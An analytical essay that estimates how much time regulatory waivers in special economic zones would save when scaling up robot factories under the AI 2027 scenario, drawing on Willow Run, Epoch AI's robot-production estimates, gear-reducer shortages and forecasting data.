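Some proposals closely resemble AI 2027's zones. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* calls for a federal programme to build data centres faster in selected regions, partly because concentrating the work means fewer people have to coordinate. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* reports that AI companies and state governments are pitching zones to fast-track data centres. The institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objects that such zones lack accountability to local people and rarely benefit them. In China, Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area hosts a cluster of robot makers and a demonstration zone with special local rules for driverless cars. The demonstration zone is a local trial under official supervision, which is much more limited than suspending the rules for a whole industry.

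Local opposition has nevertheless stopped or delayed many American projects. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion worth of data centres that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Companies were building a great many other data centres at the time. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. Federal enthusiasm for data centres did not override the vote, although the developer kept pursuing the site without the city.

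Data centres test the reply only partly, because no government yet has working superintelligence at home and a rival about to deploy its own, as in the scenario. A president in that position would have stronger reasons to override a city than any president has had over Project Blue. The opposition might be stronger too, since robot factories take up more land and would threaten the jobs of people far from the site. The AI Futures Project expects tens of trillions of dollars' worth of industry pressure against regulation, and equally strong public pressure for more of it.

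Fear of foreign rivals can also lead a government to tighten its rules. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from other countries, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary one. The case concerned access to models and not the building of factories, but the government chose to hold back its own leading company during a race with China.

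## How much time would waiving the rules save?

If the US and China both open special economic zones once they have superintelligence, builders there can skip the permits, but they still have to put up factories, install machines and find parts. The time saved depends on how much of the normal delay comes from rules. AI 2027 starts from the overall speed of wartime industry and gives no separate figure for the delay that rules cause.

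### The estimate from Willow Run

Their main example is Willow Run, a plant near Detroit where Ford made B-24 bombers. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the plant was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for it. He told Patel that superintelligence might make this three-year switch in one year.

The dates are about right. The government approached Ford in the winter of 1940–41, Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941, and the first bombers came off the line in the autumn of 1942. The plant reached one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944, a little over three years after the request. Alexander introduced the example as a conversion of car factories, but Ford built Willow Run from scratch on farmland. It is therefore a better model for building new factories in a desert zone than for converting existing ones in Detroit.

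About half of the three years came after Ford had finished its first bomber. The company spent that time training workers, many of whom quit because they couldn't find housing nearby, and keeping up with the military's design changes. Permits had little to do with these delays, so waivers could mainly speed up the first half. Alexander thinks superintelligent managers would avoid many of Ford's mistakes, which seems likely, but that time would be saved by better management rather than by waivers.

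Kokotajlo's fivefold speed-up would cut the three years to seven months. He told 80,000 Hours that Elon Musk builds up factories perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Multiplying the two gives a factor of four, which he rounded up to five. His evidence was that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has moved several times faster than its rivals.

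SpaceX also shows the limits of this kind of speed. Better management got its Starship rocket to the launch pad sooner, but the rocket then waited about two months for a license. In 2024 the company said the rocket had been ready for its fifth test flight since early August, and the Federal Aviation Administration licensed the flight in mid-October.

### Is regulation already "priced in"?

Kokotajlo thinks the wartime example already includes the delay from regulation, so he applies the same speed-up to that delay as to everything else.

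Ford did have to deal with unions, building codes and local taxes. According to a well-known story, it bent the Willow Run assembly line at a right angle to keep the plant out of a county with higher taxes. But Congress didn't pass most of the laws that now slow large projects until a generation later. These include the environmental review law and the Clean Air Act, both from 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The government also paid for Willow Run and was its only important customer, so it had little reason to obstruct the project.

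The wartime example therefore fits only if something restores the legal conditions of 1941, as the zones do in AI 2027. The one-year estimate already depends partly on the zones, so they cannot make it any shorter. In a comment on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a LessWrong post about scaling up robots, Kokotajlo gave one estimate for a world of human managers and a much faster one for a world with superintelligence. For the faster one, he assumed that the government was waiving red tape.

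Some arithmetic shows what happens if the zones never open. Let *W* be the wartime building time, *R* the extra time that modern rules add and *k* the speed-up from superintelligence. If Kokotajlo is right that the speed-up applies to everything, the total is

(*W* + *R*) / *k*.

If officials and courts keep working at their own pace, it is

*W* / *k* + *R*.

This example sets *R* at two years, the deadline that Congress set in 2023 for a full federal environmental review, though many private factories never need one. If *W* is three years and *k* is three, the first formula gives 20 months and the second gives three years, compared with one year if there were no extra rules. Waivers would save eight months in the first case and two years in the second.

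Raising *k* to five widens the disagreement. Waivers would then save only about five months on Kokotajlo's assumption but still two years on the other assumption, where waiting for approval would take up more than three quarters of the total time. So the better superintelligence is at building, the more the rules matter, unless it is equally good at speeding up planning decisions.

### Robot production under human managers

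Willow Run was a single plant making a single product. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, looks at whole industries. It estimates how many robots the world makes now, compares how fast output grew before and after sudden jumps in demand, and then checks which factories and components would run short.

In the wartime cases they considered most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2. American fighter production, for instance, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster from almost nothing, but building that industry took four years even with huge government funding.

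Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to do most manual work, so that demand is practically unlimited.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Plausible yearly rate at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | no estimate |
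| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–500 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | no separate estimate |

They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by then, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They also distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing.

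AI 2027 has robot production reaching a million a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. If they were all humanoids, that would be 750 times the 2025 humanoid output. It would also slightly exceed the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and come two years earlier.

The two forecasts are closer than they look. Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, when the shock arrives. Reaching 5–10 million a year three years later means multiplying output by 25 to 50, or doubling it every six to eight months. AI 2027 needs a 60-fold increase in one year, or a doubling every two months. That is three to four times as fast, close to the speed-up Alexander assumed. So AI 2027's starting point is reasonable, though the support isn't fully independent because both forecasts draw on the Second World War. Most of the disagreement is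 about the speed-up, for which there are no data.

The comparison is unfair to AI 2027 because the scenario's million robots are not all humanoids. If vacuum cleaners and small drones count as robots, the world already makes about four million a month, so the target would not be ambitious. The important number is how many of the scenario's robots can do useful work in a factory or a mine, and AI 2027 doesn't give it.

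The other difference is that Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They expect this feedback to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. It would help less in the first year, when there are few capable robots.

Denain and Rivière also estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, while car factories make about 0.1 vehicles. This suggests that a converted car plant would make only about one humanoid for each car it used to make, even though humanoids are much lighter. Labour looks like less of a problem than floor space. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

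### What the rules cost the first factories

The study does not model regulation, but its factory timelines offer a clue to how much time waiving the rules might save. A new robot factory in China could take six to nine months with unlimited money, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, it takes two years or more. If the Western plant takes exactly two years, the gap is 12 to 18 months.

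That gap is a rough upper limit on the time Western rules add once construction has started. Denain and Rivière don't explain it, and some of it must have other causes, such as China's experienced building crews and the many suppliers close to its factories. Tesla's plants give a hint of how much. In Shanghai, Tesla went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. In Texas, where counties have almost no zoning powers, it took about a year and a half, from the summer of 2020 to the end of 2021. In Germany, Tesla had planned to open its plant in July 2021 but didn't receive the final environmental permit until March 2022. This is weak evidence because the pandemic and parts shortages affected both Western plants, but the Texas plant suggests that at least half of the gap might remain in a place with few rules.

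These times are measured from the start of construction, so they leave out the years a project can spend in hearings and lawsuits beforehand. Waivers could therefore save much more than the 18-month ceiling on a site that neighbours are determined to block, though a superintelligence choosing among thousands of sites would presumably avoid that one.

Retrofits largely avoid the problem because an existing plant already has its zoning, its power connection and most of its permits, although new processes may need new permits. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, and Ford converted its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Waivers might save a few weeks or months on a retrofit. AI 2027 expects companies to start with existing car plants, so the first wave of robots depends less on the zones than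 the objection implies.

Even with the rules waived, the schedule is tight. In the race ending, the zones appear around the middle of 2028 and production reaches a million robots a month by the end of the year. Human managers need at least six months to refit a single plant. To meet the schedule, either superintelligence has to refit dozens of plants at once, much faster than that, or the companies have to begin under ordinary law before the zones exist.

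Rules matter more for the later waves, which need new sites. If builders can get approvals for the next factories while they are still working on the current ones, a 15-month wait delays the robot economy by 15 months in total. If they can seek approvals only after finishing each wave, the delay repeats. An economy that would have doubled every year then doubles every 27 months, and after five years it has grown less than fivefold instead of 32-fold. This is the best argument for zones as Alexander describes them, which is for the stage after the car factories. A government could get much of the same benefit by approving large areas for industry in advance.

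### The shortage of gears

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind if shown a specific bottleneck that even superintelligence couldn't speed up. People had suggested various minerals, but he had found none that came close. Denain and Rivière's study contains a better candidate.

A humanoid has 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears in its joints that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. The design studied uses six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in places like the thighs. The world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if they all went to humanoids. The supply of a second type, common in elbows, sets the same limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison.

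Building twelve million humanoids a year would take 24 times the present supply of these reducers. A waiver might help someone open a reducer factory sooner, but it would not itself produce any reducers. Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a demand shock, since making them requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of computer chips. AI 2027 needs a similar increase about two years earlier.

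Designers could avoid part of the shortage. Robots with simple grippers need fewer reducers, and wheeled machines or robotic arms can do many factory jobs. But Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most of the industry copied it, demand per robot could triple.

The shortage is also a particular problem for the United States. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect Chinese manufacturers to ship about 67% of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030, although only 11 people had contributed to that estimate. Japan makes most of the others. In a race between American and Chinese zones, China could stop selling reducers to the United States. An American president can waive American rules but not Chinese export controls, so regulation could still limit the supply of components.

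### Estimates from elsewhere

Most other published estimates cover what factories could physically produce and leave out permits. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd compared robots with cars by weight. The car industry makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if converting the factories wastes half of their capacity, they could make nearly a billion robots a year. Todd thought this might take less than five years, and that superintelligence could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in history. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years at one doubling a year.

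Todd mentions that institutions might demand better-than-human performance from robots and that a public backlash could get them banned from many uses. Both would reduce demand for robots, but he doesn't estimate how much time permits would add to building them. Weight is also a crude measure, because a kilogram of humanoid contains far more joints than a kilogram of car. Alexander said Todd's article sets out most of AI 2027's reasoning about robots, so it shouldn't count as a second opinion.

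In the LessWrong discussion of the article, Kokotajlo guessed that production could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, more than 80 times the rate in AI 2027. Todd noted there that a billion a year might require ten times the world's current lithium production. Kokotajlo's estimates differ so widely that a year or two spent getting permits is well within the uncertainty.

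*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought, divides the process into stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories copy themselves about once a year. This matches the doubling time in AI 2027, which cites Forethought's work on the subject approvingly. The yearly figure is how fast the factories could copy themselves if people allowed it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage at this stage, and whether they could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial one. One plausible source of such an advantage is cheaper and faster permission to build.

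Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anyone works out how long a given number of AIs would need to develop a specific technology. It calls comparisons with fast-breeding animals weak evidence, which also counts against AI 2027's appeal to plants and insects. It found only one public example of such work, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks. The essay doesn't discuss regulation either, but its method would suit this dispute well. Someone could assume a million superintelligences, estimate machine by machine how long they would need to refit one car plant or open one reducer factory, and then add the time for permits separately.

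Forecasts of actual events take regulation into account, because robots blocked by regulators are not counted. Metaculus forecasters currently estimate that general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. AI 2027 has robots helping to build factories about three years earlier. Forecasters do expect heavy investment, giving an 80% chance that an organisation or government will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. An older Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), covers only robots for domestic tasks and had an estimate of 3.47 million sold before 2031. Between 16 and 31 people answered each question. The forecasts don't assume superintelligence in 2027 or show how much of the expected delay comes from rules.

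The widest disagreement is over when AI could become self-sufficient. In the magazine debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thought this more likely than not within ten years. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee put his median at 50 years and gave it less than a 10% chance within 20.

Lee mentioned regulatory approval among several reasons Waymo will need years to expand. His main example was a company whose delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years earlier but still aren't everywhere, which he blamed on repairs, maintenance and thin profits. He also expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable machines. Cotra replied that software is probably the main thing holding robots back, and that AI could improve it quickly.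 Neither treated permits as the main obstacle, so waiving the rules would probably move their dates by much less than the 40-year gap between those dates.
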